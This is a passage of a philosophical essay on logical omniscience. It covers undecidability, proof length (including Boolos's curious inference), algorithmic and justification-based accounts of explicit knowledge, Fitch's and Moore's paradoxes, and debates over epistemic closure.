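We can describe how any program works in finitely many first-order sentences, chosen so that "this program stops" follows from them if and only if the program does stop. A test for first-order consequence would therefore determine whether any given program stops, as H would.

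If the program stops, a reasoner who holds such a description will eventually derive that it does. If it never stops, she may search forever without learning that there is nothing to find. Sometimes she can construct a small model in which E is true and φ is false, which shows that φ does not follow from E. But suppose she holds that every object has a successor, that no two objects share a successor, and that some object is not a successor of anything. Only an infinite collection can satisfy all three, so she will never show that they are consistent by trying finite models. She could do so by pointing to the natural numbers, but no method for showing consistency works in every case.

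She also cannot work out in advance how much time would be "enough" in first-order logic. Suppose she could calculate, from the lengths of E and φ, a limit on how long the shortest derivation might be. She could then check every derivation up to that length, and if none ended in φ, she would know that φ does not follow. Church and Turing proved that no general test for this exists, so she cannot calculate such a limit. Whatever rule she uses, some consequences have shortest derivations longer than it predicts.

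### Arithmetic and incompleteness

The Peano axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic, specify how zero, successor, addition and multiplication behave, and include a principle of induction. In second-order logic, induction is a single sentence, which states that if a set contains zero and the successor of each number in it, then it contains every number. First-order Peano arithmetic cannot quantify over sets of numbers, so it replaces this sentence with infinitely many axioms, one for each condition that its language can express.

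Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that anything that satisfies the second-order axioms of arithmetic is a copy of the natural numbers. So a sentence of arithmetic follows from these axioms exactly when it is true of the natural numbers. Someone who accepts the axioms therefore implicitly knows every truth of arithmetic, including whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted.

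No procedure can list all these truths. For any program, we can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the program never stops on its own text. If a procedure listed every truth of arithmetic, we could wait for this sentence or its negation to appear, which would again let us do the job of H. So second-order logic has no counterpart of the completeness theorem. For any sound set of rules whose applications a computer can check, there are second-order consequences that the rules can't derive.

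Each procedure misses some truths, but no truth is beyond every procedure, because for any given truth there is a trivial program that just prints it. A reasoner could add a missing truth to her axioms, but her enlarged system would then miss another. She would also need some reason to believe the new axiom, which her old rules could not supply.

People often cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 here, but they give no example of a first-order consequence that reasoning cannot reach, because by the completeness theorem every such consequence can be derived. The first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, applies to any consistent theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. For any such theory, there is a sentence G in its language that can be neither proved nor refuted from its axioms. In first-order Peano arithmetic,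 for example, G cannot be derived from the axioms, so by the completeness theorem it does not follow from them. The axioms have a model, with extra objects besides the ordinary numbers, in which G is false. A reasoner who holds these axioms and fails to derive G has therefore missed nothing in Cn(E).

G can count as implicit knowledge if we define implicit knowledge by the reasoner's information state. If her information rules out every structure except the ordinary natural numbers, and G is true of them, then she implicitly knows G in Hintikka's sense, even though G does not follow from her first-order axioms. Philosophers disagree about whether a finite mind can single out the ordinary numbers. If it cannot, nobody implicitly knows G merely by accepting those axioms.

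According to the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic can argue that they are consistent because true sentences never imply a contradiction, but this argument adds to E the premise that all the axioms are true. She may well be entitled to that premise, but it is not one of the axioms, and the language of arithmetic cannot express it.

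### The cost of testing consequence

Propositional logic has none of these problems, because a truth table shows whether any given sentence φ follows from the premises. The table lists each way of making the atomic sentences true or false, and φ follows if it is true in every row where all the premises are true. With 100 atomic sentences, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

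Programs now settle many problems with thousands of atomic sentences by using better methods than writing out the table, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A single row is enough to show that φ does not follow, and anyone who has found that row can check it quickly. That φ does follow is a claim about every row, so no single row can show it.

Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length n of the problem, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that one can check in polynomial time, and co-NP is the class for which every "no" has such evidence. The question whether φ follows is co-NP-complete, which means that it belongs to co-NP and that one can quickly translate every other question in co-NP into it. A method that tested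 propositional consequence quickly in every case would therefore answer every question in co-NP quickly, and every question in NP as well. It would also make it possible to factor large numbers quickly, and much of modern encryption relies on this being hard. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it does not.

Even a reasoner who always guessed the right next step would have to write out the proof, and the shortest proof might be too long. How long it is depends on her rules. Many automated provers use resolution, a rule that infers "A or B" from "A or p" and "B or not p". To show that φ follows from some premises, one uses resolution to derive a contradiction from the premises and "not φ". The pigeonhole principle says that if n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, two of them share a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the number of lines in even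 the shortest resolution proof of this principle grows exponentially with n.

Most people see that the pigeonhole principle is true as soon as they count the pigeons and the holes. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives the everyday example of 20 people with only 15 handouts, some of whom will have to share. He also considers 100 people who each live in one of 99 houses. Obviously two of them share a house, but he guesses that a first-order proof of this that did not mention numbers or sets would need more than 10⁸ symbols. On his desktop computer, an automated prover took about 21 minutes to prove the propositional version with n = 7.

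Ketland reports that Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that the pigeonhole principle has polynomial-size proofs. Buss was working in ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic, which are stronger than resolution. The estimated upper bound on their size was n²⁰, which is 10⁴⁰ when n is 100. The real proofs may be much shorter, but a polynomial bound alone does not guarantee that a proof is short enough to produce in practice.

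Deciding the sentences of some richer logics takes a great deal of computation, and we can prove this without assuming anything unproved about NP. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, consider a restricted second-order language about whole numbers in which some procedure can decide every sentence. They prove that a circuit able to decide all sentences of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Even with gates no bigger than protons, such a circuit would not fit in the known universe. The bound applies to a single circuit that decides all these sentences, and many of the individual sentences are easy to decide.

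### A short argument with an enormous proof

The philosopher George Boolos found a first-order argument that anyone can write on a postcard, but whose first-order proof nobody could ever write down. He published it in 1987 as "A Curious Inference". Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out. In slightly more familiar notation, the premises are:

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s(1).
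2. For every x, f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))).
3. For every n and x, f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)).
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has D, then s(x) has D.

Read s(x) as "the number after x", and write 5 for s(s(s(s(1)))). The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The number f(5, 5) must have D, because premises 4 and 5 imply that 1, 2, 3 and so on all have it. The difficulty is that f grows extremely fast. Its first row doubles x, its second row gives powers of 2, and each later row repeats the operation of the row before.

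| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 2s |

A tower of 2s is 2 raised to the power of 2 raised to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of four 2s equals 65,536, and a tower of five is a number with 19,729 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The number f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table.

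The obvious first-order proof computes f(5, 5) and then applies premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches that number. Boolos proved that, in the textbook system he chose, every derivation of the conclusion has at least f(4, 4) symbols, so no creature or device could ever write one down. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, give an even larger figure, on the order of f(5, 5) steps, for systems in which one cannot prove a lemma and then use it.

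In second-order logic the proof takes a page or two. It relies on comprehension, the principle that for any condition there is a set of exactly the objects that meet it. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. In Ketland's version, the proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. N is itself inductive, because 1 belongs to every inductive set, and if x belongs to them all then so does s(x). So N contains 5.
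2. By premise 1, f(1, 1) is s(1), which is in N. By premise 2, if f(1, x) is in N, then so is f(1, s(x)). The set of all x for which f(1, x) is in N is therefore inductive, so it contains everything in N.
3. Suppose that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. By premise 1, f(s(n), 1) is in N. If f(s(n), x) is in N, then by premise 3 and the supposition, f(s(n), s(x)) is in N too. So f(s(n), x) is in N for every x in N.
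4. By steps 2 and 3, the set of all n such that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N is inductive. It therefore contains 5, and so f(5, 5) is in N.
5. By premises 4 and 5, the objects that have D form an inductive set. Since f(5, 5) belongs to every inductive set, it has D.

At no point does the proof calculate f(5, 5).

In Konolige's terms, a reasoner with a full set of first-order rules has R(E) = Cn(E), so the conclusion is already in R(E). Yet she can never reach it in practice, while a reasoner who also has comprehension can reach it in an afternoon. Adding a rule can therefore matter a great deal even when it makes no new first-order sentence derivable in principle. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) point out in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that computer science students learn that a more expressive logic takes more computation, whereas in this example it takes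 less.

Other examples follow from a result that Ketland cites, which Gödel announced in 1936, about systems of arithmetic of increasing order. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many sentences provable in both of two successive systems such that, if the shortest proof in the stronger system has length n, the shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(n).

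Boolos argued that, since we readily recognise that his inference is valid, no standard first-order system can be a good idealisation of how people recognise logical consequences. I think the handouts are better evidence for this than his own example, because most people would need some help with f but nobody needs help with the handouts. Ketland's conclusion is about nominalists, who deny that numbers and sets exist. The short proofs assume that such things exist, and he argues that without that assumption nominalists have no good reason to think these inferences are valid.

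Once someone has defined N, the rest of the proof is fairly routine. Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, and none could solve it unaided. When they supplied definitions of "inductive" and "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set" by hand, several provers found a short proof and derived the lemmas without help. A single definition combining the two was also enough, and in one such version the prover E finished in a few milliseconds. Benzmüller and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that such provers still do not generally introduce the definitions they need.

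### Explicit knowledge as the output of an algorithm

If the cost of an answer depends on how one looks for it, an account of explicit knowledge might start from the method that the agent actually uses. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed this in 1994 under the name algorithmic knowledge. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, give the definition. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence φ and the agent's current state, always stops, and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". They write K for implicit knowledge, defined in Hintikka's way, and X for explicit knowledge:

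Xφ is true at a state if and only if the agent's algorithm outputs "Yes" for φ at that state.

The algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when Kφ is true and "No" only when Kφ is false. It is complete for φ if it answers "Yes" or "No" at every state, and never "?".

If the algorithm is both sound and complete for φ, explicit and implicit knowledge of φ coincide. Suppose the agent implicitly knows φ. The algorithm cannot output "No", because it is sound, and it cannot output "?", because it is complete for φ. It therefore outputs "Yes", so the agent explicitly knows φ. The converse follows from soundness alone.

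In propositional logic, an algorithm that builds truth tables is sound and complete for deciding whether any sentence follows from the agent's finite list of premises, though it may take trillions of years to finish. Church and Turing proved that no algorithm that always stops can do this in first-order logic. A sound algorithm that always stops must therefore output "?" for some sentences, including some that do follow from the premises. If it recognised every sentence that follows, any other output would show that a sentence doesn't follow, and the algorithm would decide every case.

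However, soundness seems too weak for knowledge. Suppose a conjecture in arithmetic is true but unproved, and a program outputs "Yes" for this conjecture and "?" for everything else. The program is sound, because mathematical truths hold at all possible worlds, and it is even complete for the conjecture. But someone who owned the program would not know that the conjecture is true. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, prove that for any finite set of sentences, some algorithm makes exactly those sentences the agent's explicit knowledge. So the definition itself places almost no restriction on how the agent gets her answers.

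Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, describes a narrower kind of algorithm that avoids this objection. The agent starts from her observations and explicitly knows what she can derive from them with a given set of rules, as in Konolige's model. One of his examples is an adversary who intercepts encrypted messages. The adversary has whatever he receives, and if he has an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, he also has the message inside. Suppose that he intercepts three things:

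- a message locked with one key,
- the key that opens this message, itself locked with a second key,
- the key that opens the second lock.

The adversary uses the third item to open the second, and the second's contents to open the first. If he had not intercepted the third item, he could not derive the message with his rules. Yet he might still know it implicitly. In the RSA system, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and this product determines the private key, which decrypts the messages. Anyone who sees the public key therefore has all the information needed to work out the private one, but the adversary lacks a way to factor the product in a reasonable time. Pucella calls explicit knowledge "feasible" when the algorithm that produces it is efficient, for example when it runs in polynomial time.

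An agent can also save time by accepting some risk of error. Halpern and Pucella extend the definition to algorithms that toss coins and sometimes give wrong answers, and they warn that a "Yes" from a reliable algorithm need not make φ probable. Suppose an algorithm outputs "Yes" for every true sentence and for 1 in 100 false ones. If only 1 in 1,000 of the sentences we ask about is true, the algorithm will output "Yes" for that one and for about 10 of the others, so only about 1 "Yes" in 11 is correct. A "Yes" is evidence for φ, but how probable it makes φ depends on how likely φ was beforehand.

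### Proof size and what counts as knowing

Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets use complexity to judge whole logics of knowledge. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014), they compare chess with tic-tac-toe. In both games the rules determine whether a player can avoid losing, but an average adult can work this out only for tic-tac-toe. They argue that theories which merely let an agent know some consequences and not others cannot explain this, because the games differ in how much work it takes to find the answer.

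They propose two tests for a logic that contains sentences of the form "F is known":

- **Weak test:** whenever "F is known" is a theorem, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of "F is known".
- **Strong test:** there is an algorithm that finds such a proof in polynomial time, given "F is known".

Artemov and Kuznets say that a logic that fails suffers from infeasible logical omniscience. On the usual assumptions in complexity theory, standard epistemic logics fail both tests. In these logics, "F is known" is written KF, which is one symbol longer than F, and KF is a theorem exactly when F is. If such a logic passed the weak test, every theorem F would have a proof of polynomial length. The theorems include all propositional tautologies, so every tautology would have a short proof that could be checked quickly, and NP would equal co-NP. If the logic passed the strong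 test, P would equal NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Artemov and Kuznets hold that Duc's ⟨F⟩K has the same problem, because its form is the same however much thought the agent needs.

As an alternative, they recommend justification logic, which Artemov introduced in the 1990s. It replaces KF with t:F, read "t is a justification for F". If s justifies F → G and t justifies F, then s·t justifies G. So if u justifies p, v justifies p → q and w justifies q → r, then w·(v·u) justifies r. This expression records which premises the agent used and in what order, and it gets longer as the reasoning does. In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), they report that justification logics pass both tests, provided that the claim to knowledge also specifies which axioms its basic justifications stand for.

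It makes sense to count the justification as part of the claim because, as Artemov and Kuznets remark, stating Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anyone to know that it was true. But the strong test measures how hard it is to reconstruct a proof from t and F together, which reveals little about how hard it was to find t. A logic can pass even if its agents spend centuries looking for justifications. The tests therefore show whether a way of writing down knowledge reflects the work needed to acquire it, but not how much of that work a particular reasoner can do.

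The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that what people ordinarily call knowing already depends partly on how much computation is needed. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he considers the largest prime known at the time, p = 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. Let p′ be the next prime after p. There are infinitely many primes, so p′ exists, and "the first prime larger than p" describes it exactly, but nobody would have called p′ a known prime. Aaronson suggests that the difference is that we have a fast way to produce the digits of p, while nobody has a method for p′ that they can prove to be fast. Whether the digits have been written out doesn't explain the difference, because mathematicians would happily call a prime of p's form known even if it had too many digits to print.

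He thinks complexity can help with logical omniscience in the same way, by distinguishing consequences that people can readily produce from those that merely follow. This seems right to me, but polynomial time is only a rough guide to what a bounded reasoner can do. A polynomial method that takes n²⁰ steps needs 10⁴⁰ of them when n = 100, about eight billion times the number of rows in the truth table for 100 atomic sentences. Yet an exponential method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps needs only about three when n = 1,000.

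## Can making something explicit turn it false?

Suppose a mathematician is trying to prove a conjecture that follows from her axioms, and she has correctly noted that she does not explicitly know it yet. Her axioms and her note together imply the statement "the conjecture is true and I do not explicitly know it." This statement becomes false as soon as she proves the conjecture, so she could not come to know the statement explicitly even with unlimited time and memory.

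The consequence has this form:

M: p, and I do not explicitly know p.

### Implicitly known but never explicitly

Take again the woman who could count the windows of her childhood home from memory, at a time before she has counted them. Let p be "the house has fourteen windows". Suppose she considers two worlds possible, which differ only in whether it is raining at the house. In both worlds p is true and she is unaware of p. In awareness logic, explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness, so we can argue as follows:

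1. Since p is true in both worlds, she implicitly knows p.
2. Since she is unaware of p in both worlds, she does not explicitly know p in either.
3. M is therefore true in both worlds, so she implicitly knows M.

The argument relies on her being unaware of p in every world she considers possible. If she had already counted the windows in one of them, M would be false there, and she would not know M even implicitly. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* excludes such cases by requiring that an agent be aware of the same sentences in every world she considers possible. Under Levesque's definition, M is implicit only if it follows from sentences the reasoner holds, so she must hold a sentence about her own state, as the mathematician does.

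To prove that nobody can explicitly know M, we need two assumptions. Whatever an agent explicitly knows is true, and an agent who explicitly knows a conjunction explicitly knows both of its parts. Suppose that an agent did explicitly know M:

1. Ex(p ∧ ¬Exp). This is the supposition.
2. Exp ∧ Ex¬Exp. She knows both parts of the conjunction.
3. ¬Exp. This follows from the second half of line 2, because what she knows is true.
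4. Exp ∧ ¬Exp. This follows from lines 2 and 3, and it is a contradiction.

The philosopher G. E. Moore had noticed something similar about belief. "P, but I don't believe it" can be true, yet is absurd to assert. Ludwig Wittgenstein named this Moore's paradox, as *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) recounts, and Hintikka discussed the version for knowledge in the 1960s.

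The proof has to change for belief, because beliefs can be false. Someone who believes both p and "I do not believe p" is wrong about herself, but her beliefs do not contradict each other until she also notices that she believes p. According to *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), the belief version therefore requires consistent beliefs and positive introspection, meaning that an agent who believes something also believes that she believes it.

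Frederic Fitch published the argument about knowledge in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) reports that he had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Alonzo Church. In the usual presentation, K means that someone knows the sentence at some time, not that a particular agent knows it, and the conclusion is that if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known by someone at some time. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) notes that the reasoning works for any operator that applies only to truths and distributes over conjunction. Explicit knowledge is such an operator under our two assumptions.

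Fitch's argument applies to implicit knowledge if we assume that an agent can make explicit whatever she implicitly knows, and that her information always settles what she does and does not explicitly know. If she knew some p only implicitly, she would also implicitly know M, that p is true and she does not explicitly know it. She could then come to know M explicitly, which Fitch's proof shows is impossible. So, given the second assumption, an agent who can make all her implicit knowledge explicit has already done so.

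The last step uses classical logic. Intuitionistic logic does not let one infer a sentence from its double negation, so it allows only the conclusion that she knows nothing merely implicitly, not that everything she implicitly knows is explicit. But switching to intuitionistic logic does not make it possible for M itself to become explicit, because the four-line proof is valid there too.

### Before the conjunction is split

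The assumption about conjunctions fails in Duc's logic, where an agent may know "A and B" without yet knowing A. Suppose a colleague leaves the mathematician a reliable note that says, "If my office light is on, the journal has accepted your paper and you don't explicitly know that it has." She sees that the light is on and infers the conjunction by modus ponens. She needs a second inference to extract "the journal has accepted my paper". Between the two inferences, she explicitly knows an instance of M that is still true.

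Splitting the conjunction makes its second half false. This leads to a contradiction only if knowledge must persist, so that she still knows the whole conjunction afterwards. She would then know that the journal has accepted her paper, and also know that she does not know this. Without persistence, she gives up the conjunction.

Duc therefore restricts persistence to sentences whose truth does not change with time or with the agent's reasoning. He builds them from plain facts about the world using "and", "or" and "the agent knows that". This excludes "I do not know that q", because the agent may later come to know q by reasoning. "I know that q" is allowed if q is, because an agent who forgets nothing will still know it later.

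Mathematicians often know that they have yet to draw a particular conclusion, and this is one reason they keep working. Without the restriction, nobody who is one step away from a conclusion could know this, because she would still have to know it after taking the step that makes it false.

A computer program that stores sentences might well hold "A and B" without holding A until it splits the conjunction. It is harder to imagine a person who understands and accepts "it is cold and it is raining" but does not yet know that it is cold. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that knowing a conjunction always brings knowledge of its parts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago with versions of Fitch's paradox that do not need to assume that it does.

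We can do without it here too, by never joining the two halves of M. At first, the mathematician implicitly knows the conjecture and explicitly knows "I do not explicitly know the conjecture". To make everything she implicitly knows explicit, she would have to explicitly know both sentences at once. But if she explicitly knows the conjecture, the other sentence is false, so she cannot know it. This argument assumes only that whatever is known is true. Earlier, a reasoner with persistent knowledge could eventually hold any finite list of consequences together, but here the mathematician cannot hold even these two.

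### What one may come to know

Reasoning about ordinary facts doesn't change what a reasoner implicitly knows, so deduction moves it toward a fixed target. This depends on the reasoner keeping everything it already held, but the mathematician has to discard her note when she finds the proof.

The same thing happens in the model of the windows. *The Dynamics of Awareness* (van Benthem and Velázquez Quesada, 2011) describes acts that add a sentence to what an agent is aware of. If the woman's reasoning adds p, both worlds remain possible, but she now explicitly knows p in each. This makes M false in both, so she goes from implicitly knowing that M is true to implicitly knowing that it is false.

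She therefore cannot make explicit everything she implicitly knew at the start, however much time and memory she has. Her explicit and implicit knowledge would nevertheless coincide in this model if she became aware of every sentence, but she would then no longer implicitly know M.

Van Benthem describes the general pattern for public announcements in *What One May Come to Know*. A truthful announcement of a sentence removes every world where the sentence is false. When someone announces a plain fact, everyone then knows it, and van Benthem calls such statements self-fulfilling. But if someone truthfully tells you "p, and you do not know p", you learn p, which makes the statement false, and he calls such statements self-refuting. In *To Be Announced* (2020), this example, known as a Moore sentence, still counts as knowable in one sense, because after the announcement you know that it is false.

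Self-refuting statements can be very informative. In a well-known puzzle, two of three children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees only the other two foreheads. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether any of them knows if she is muddy herself. At first they all say no. But each muddy child can reason that if she were clean, the one muddy child she sees would have seen two clean foreheads and known at once. When the father asks again, both muddy children know. Saying that they didn't know gave them information they needed to find out, and so helped make that statement false.

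One might try to set self-refuting sentences aside and claim only that an agent can come to know any truth that it is consistent for her to know. The philosopher Neil Tennant proposed a restriction of this kind in reply to Fitch. Van Benthem shows that it does not secure what an agent can learn in her actual situation. His example is "either p is true and I don't know p, or I know that p is false". An agent can consistently know this, since she knows it whenever she knows that p is false. Now suppose that p is true, but she also considers possible a world where p is false:

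- The sentence is true in the actual world, because p is true there and she does not know it.
- It is false in the other world, where p is false but she does not know that it is. So she does not yet know the sentence.
- The only truthful announcement that changes her information removes the other world. She then knows p, and both halves of the sentence are false.

Van Benthem warns that deduction changes none of his models, so his results about announcements do not automatically apply to reasoning. But we can adapt the example to the windows by replacing "know" with "explicitly know", so that the sentence becomes "p is true, but the woman does not explicitly know p". She implicitly knows this sentence, because in both worlds p is true and she does not explicitly know it. To entertain the sentence she has to entertain p, which makes her knowledge of p explicit and the sentence false. So the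 claim that reasoning can make all implicit knowledge explicit would fail even with Tennant's restriction, at least if being aware of a sentence involves being aware of its parts.

Only the woman makes the sentence false by coming to know it. Her brother, for example, may explicitly know both that the house has fourteen windows and that she has not worked this out.

### Adding a date

Perhaps M seems impossible to make explicit without becoming false only because it is about the present, which changes as she reasons. Suppose the woman has not counted the windows at noon but has counted them by five past. She can then explicitly know "the house has fourteen windows, and at noon I did not explicitly know that it has". Further reasoning cannot make this false, so she can continue to know it.

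Duc accepts a principle of this kind. He finds it reasonable that an agent who does not know A could know at the next moment that she did not know A at the previous one. He rejects the claim that she can always come to know by introspection that she does not know A, because she may have learned A in the meantime. Van Benthem's *Actions That Make Us Know* (2006) gives a similar principle for announcements, using an operator that means "at the preceding stage". After a truthful announcement of any sentence, everyone knows that the sentence was true just before the announcement.

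The dated reply resembles one that Dorothy Edgington gave to Fitch. She argued that people in another possible situation could know that p is actually true and that nobody actually knows it. Williamson objected that it is unclear how people in a merely possible situation could think about our situation in particular, since nothing connects them to it. The dated reply avoids this difficulty because the woman's memory connects her to what she was thinking at noon. She does need a memory or record of when she worked things out, and some way of telling the time.

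The reply solves much of the problem. The woman can keep what she knew about herself at noon by putting it in the past tense, and the mathematician can replace her note with "on Monday I did not explicitly know the conjecture". But nobody can explicitly know at noon both that p is true and that she does not explicitly know p at noon. The original proof still applies if we add "at noon" to every mention of explicit knowledge. As long as someone knows something only implicitly, and her information covers her own state, there is a truth about the present that she can make explicit only later.

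Adding a date also doesn't help with "p, and I never explicitly know p", which is closer to the sentence Fitch used. Anyone who explicitly knew this sentence would explicitly know p, which would make the sentence false. For a reasoner who has no limits and eventually draws every consequence, no sentence of this form is true when p follows from what she holds. But the reasoner described earlier holds p and p → q and spends eternity on other inferences. If she also holds a true description of the routine she will always follow, it follows from what she holds that q is true and that she will never infer it. She cannot make this consequence explicit, with or without a date, even though she has unlimited time and memory.

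## Should a reasoner believe everything that follows from what it believes?

Most consequences stay true when a reasoner works them out. But a person can deduce a true conclusion from premises she knows and still not know the conclusion, and sometimes she would do better not to believe it.

In Hintikka's model, agents know every consequence of what they know, whether or not they have deduced it. Epistemologists have mostly debated a weaker claim, the knowledge-closure principle, which covers only consequences that someone believes because she sees that they follow. Marc Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, states one version for a single premise and another for several:

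- **Single-premise closure:** if you know P, and you believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q.
- **Multi-premise closure:** if you know each of several premises, and you believe Q because together they imply it, then you know Q.

The word "because" excludes someone who knows P but believes Q out of wishful thinking. John Hawthorne's popular version applies when you competently deduce Q from P, come to believe Q as a result, and know P throughout. The last condition, like Duc's persistence axiom, rules out losing a premise during the deduction. No version requires anyone to deduce anything, so a person can satisfy the principle even if their beliefs are far from a fixed point.

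### A zebra or a painted mule?

Fred Dretske proposed a famous counterexample in 1970. You are at the zoo, looking at an animal in the zebra enclosure.

1. The animal looks like a zebra, and on that basis you know that it is one.
2. No zebra is a mule, so it follows that the animal is not a mule painted to look like a zebra.
3. You notice this, and come to believe that it is not a painted mule.
4. By single-premise closure, you know that it is not a painted mule.

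Dretske rejected step 4. You have not washed the animal or tested its DNA, and a well-painted mule would look the same. On his account, knowledge requires a reason that you would not have if your belief were false. If the animal were not a zebra, it would be something like a rhino and would not look like a zebra, so its appearance is a good enough reason for the premise that it is a zebra. But if it were a painted mule, it would still look like a zebra, so its appearance is not a good enough reason for the conclusion that it is not a painted mule.

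Robert Nozick reached the same conclusion from a similar theory and used it against scepticism. He held that you can know you have hands without knowing that you are not a handless brain in a vat with exactly your experiences. Luper (2012), in *The epistemic closure principle*, gives the general form of such arguments against closure. According to these arguments, nobody can know certain propositions without special measures, but closure would let us know them by deducing them from ordinary claims.

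The deduction is odd because what you see is evidence for its premise but, if anything, evidence against its conclusion. Suppose that of 1,000 enclosures, 900 hold zebras, 99 hold animals that look nothing like zebras, and one holds a painted mule. Before you look, the chance that yours holds a zebra is 90%, and the chance that it does not hold a painted mule is 99.9%. You then see an animal that looks like a zebra, so yours must be one of 901 enclosures, 900 of which hold zebras. Both chances are now about 99.89%, which means the first has risen and the second has fallen slightly.

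Defenders of closure can accept these numbers. The conclusion is still as probable as the premise, and Peter Klein argued that in such cases you already know the conclusion from background evidence, such as the fact that reputable zoos do not paint their mules. Knowledge closure then survives, but your knowledge of the conclusion did not come from the deduction. Transmission is the stronger claim that you know the conclusion because you deduced it. A reasoner who hopes to gain knowledge by thinking needs transmission as well as closure.

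The main argument for closure is that it seems obvious. Hawthorne and Timothy Williamson hold that deduction is a way of extending what we know, and that it would be bizarre to say "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat". Alspector-Kelly, who rejects closure, replies that similar remarks about other people can sound fine. In his example, he and his wife read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she buys coffee, he asks the ticket agent, who assures him that the timetable has not changed. He would say that his wife knows when the train leaves, but not that she knows the timetable is unchanged.

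It is also hard to reject closure only where it causes trouble. From "it is a zebra" you can infer "either it is a zebra or it is not a painted mule". Since no zebra is a mule, that sentence is equivalent to "it is not a painted mule". To block the conclusion, you must deny either that people can come to know "P or Q" by deducing it from P, or that they can come to know a sentence by deducing it from an equivalent one. Dretske and Nozick accepted both principles, so their accounts are inconsistent as they stand. Dretske's requirement is also too strong in other cases. If you left a glass of ice cubes on a hot patio four hours ago, you know they have melted, although you would believe this even if someone had moved the glass to the fridge.

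Williamson and others prefer to require that a belief be safe, meaning true in all nearby possible situations in which you hold it. If no zoo in any nearby situation paints its mules, then both of your beliefs are safe, and closure holds in this case. But Alspector-Kelly objects that your belief that the animal is not a painted mule would be just as safe if you had taken it from an astrologer. Safety theorists can reasonably answer that knowledge requires more than safety, but this doesn't explain what the deduction contributed.

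Both sides have appealed to how people ordinarily talk about knowledge. *An Open and Shut Case* reports five studies of such talk, which found that people were ambivalent and did not generally endorse an unqualified closure principle.

According to Dretske, a person can deduce some consequences of what she knows without coming to know them. Klein thinks she does know them, but only because she had other grounds for believing them. On either view, reasoning alone does not turn every consequence of her knowledge into new explicit knowledge. The disputed cases depend on evidence that would look the same if the conclusion were false. A mathematician who deduces a theorem from her axioms does not usually rely on such evidence, so these cases give her little reason to doubt the theorem.

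### A hundred premises

Multi-premise closure faces its own difficulty because small risks add up. Suppose a reasoner has 100 premises, each 99% probable on her evidence and independent of the others. The probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On one simple theory, some unusual cases aside, a person knows a true sentence if she believes it and it is probable enough on her evidence. If the threshold is 95%, she can join five of these premises into one sentence and still know it, but not six.

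Deduction from a single premise does not carry this risk. If P implies Q, then Q is true in every case where P is, so Q is at least as probable as P. The risk arises when a conclusion drawn from many premises needs all of them to be true. A conclusion that needs only some of them, such as "at least one of the 100 premises is true", may still be very probable.

How much the probability falls depends on how the premises are related. If all 100 come from a witness who is right about everything or wrong about everything, their conjunction is 99% probable. If each premise is that a different ticket will lose in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each is 99% probable, but their conjunction is certainly false. Henry Kyburg drew attention to this lottery paradox in 1961. Many philosophers respond that nobody knows before the draw that a given ticket will lose.

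That response is less convincing for the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every statement in her long book and believes each one. In the preface she apologises for the errors that surely remain, since most long books contain some. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but her statements together imply that the book contains no errors. Suppose she has in fact made no mistakes and knows each statement to be true. By multi-premise closure, she could come to know that the whole book is correct just by joining its statements together.

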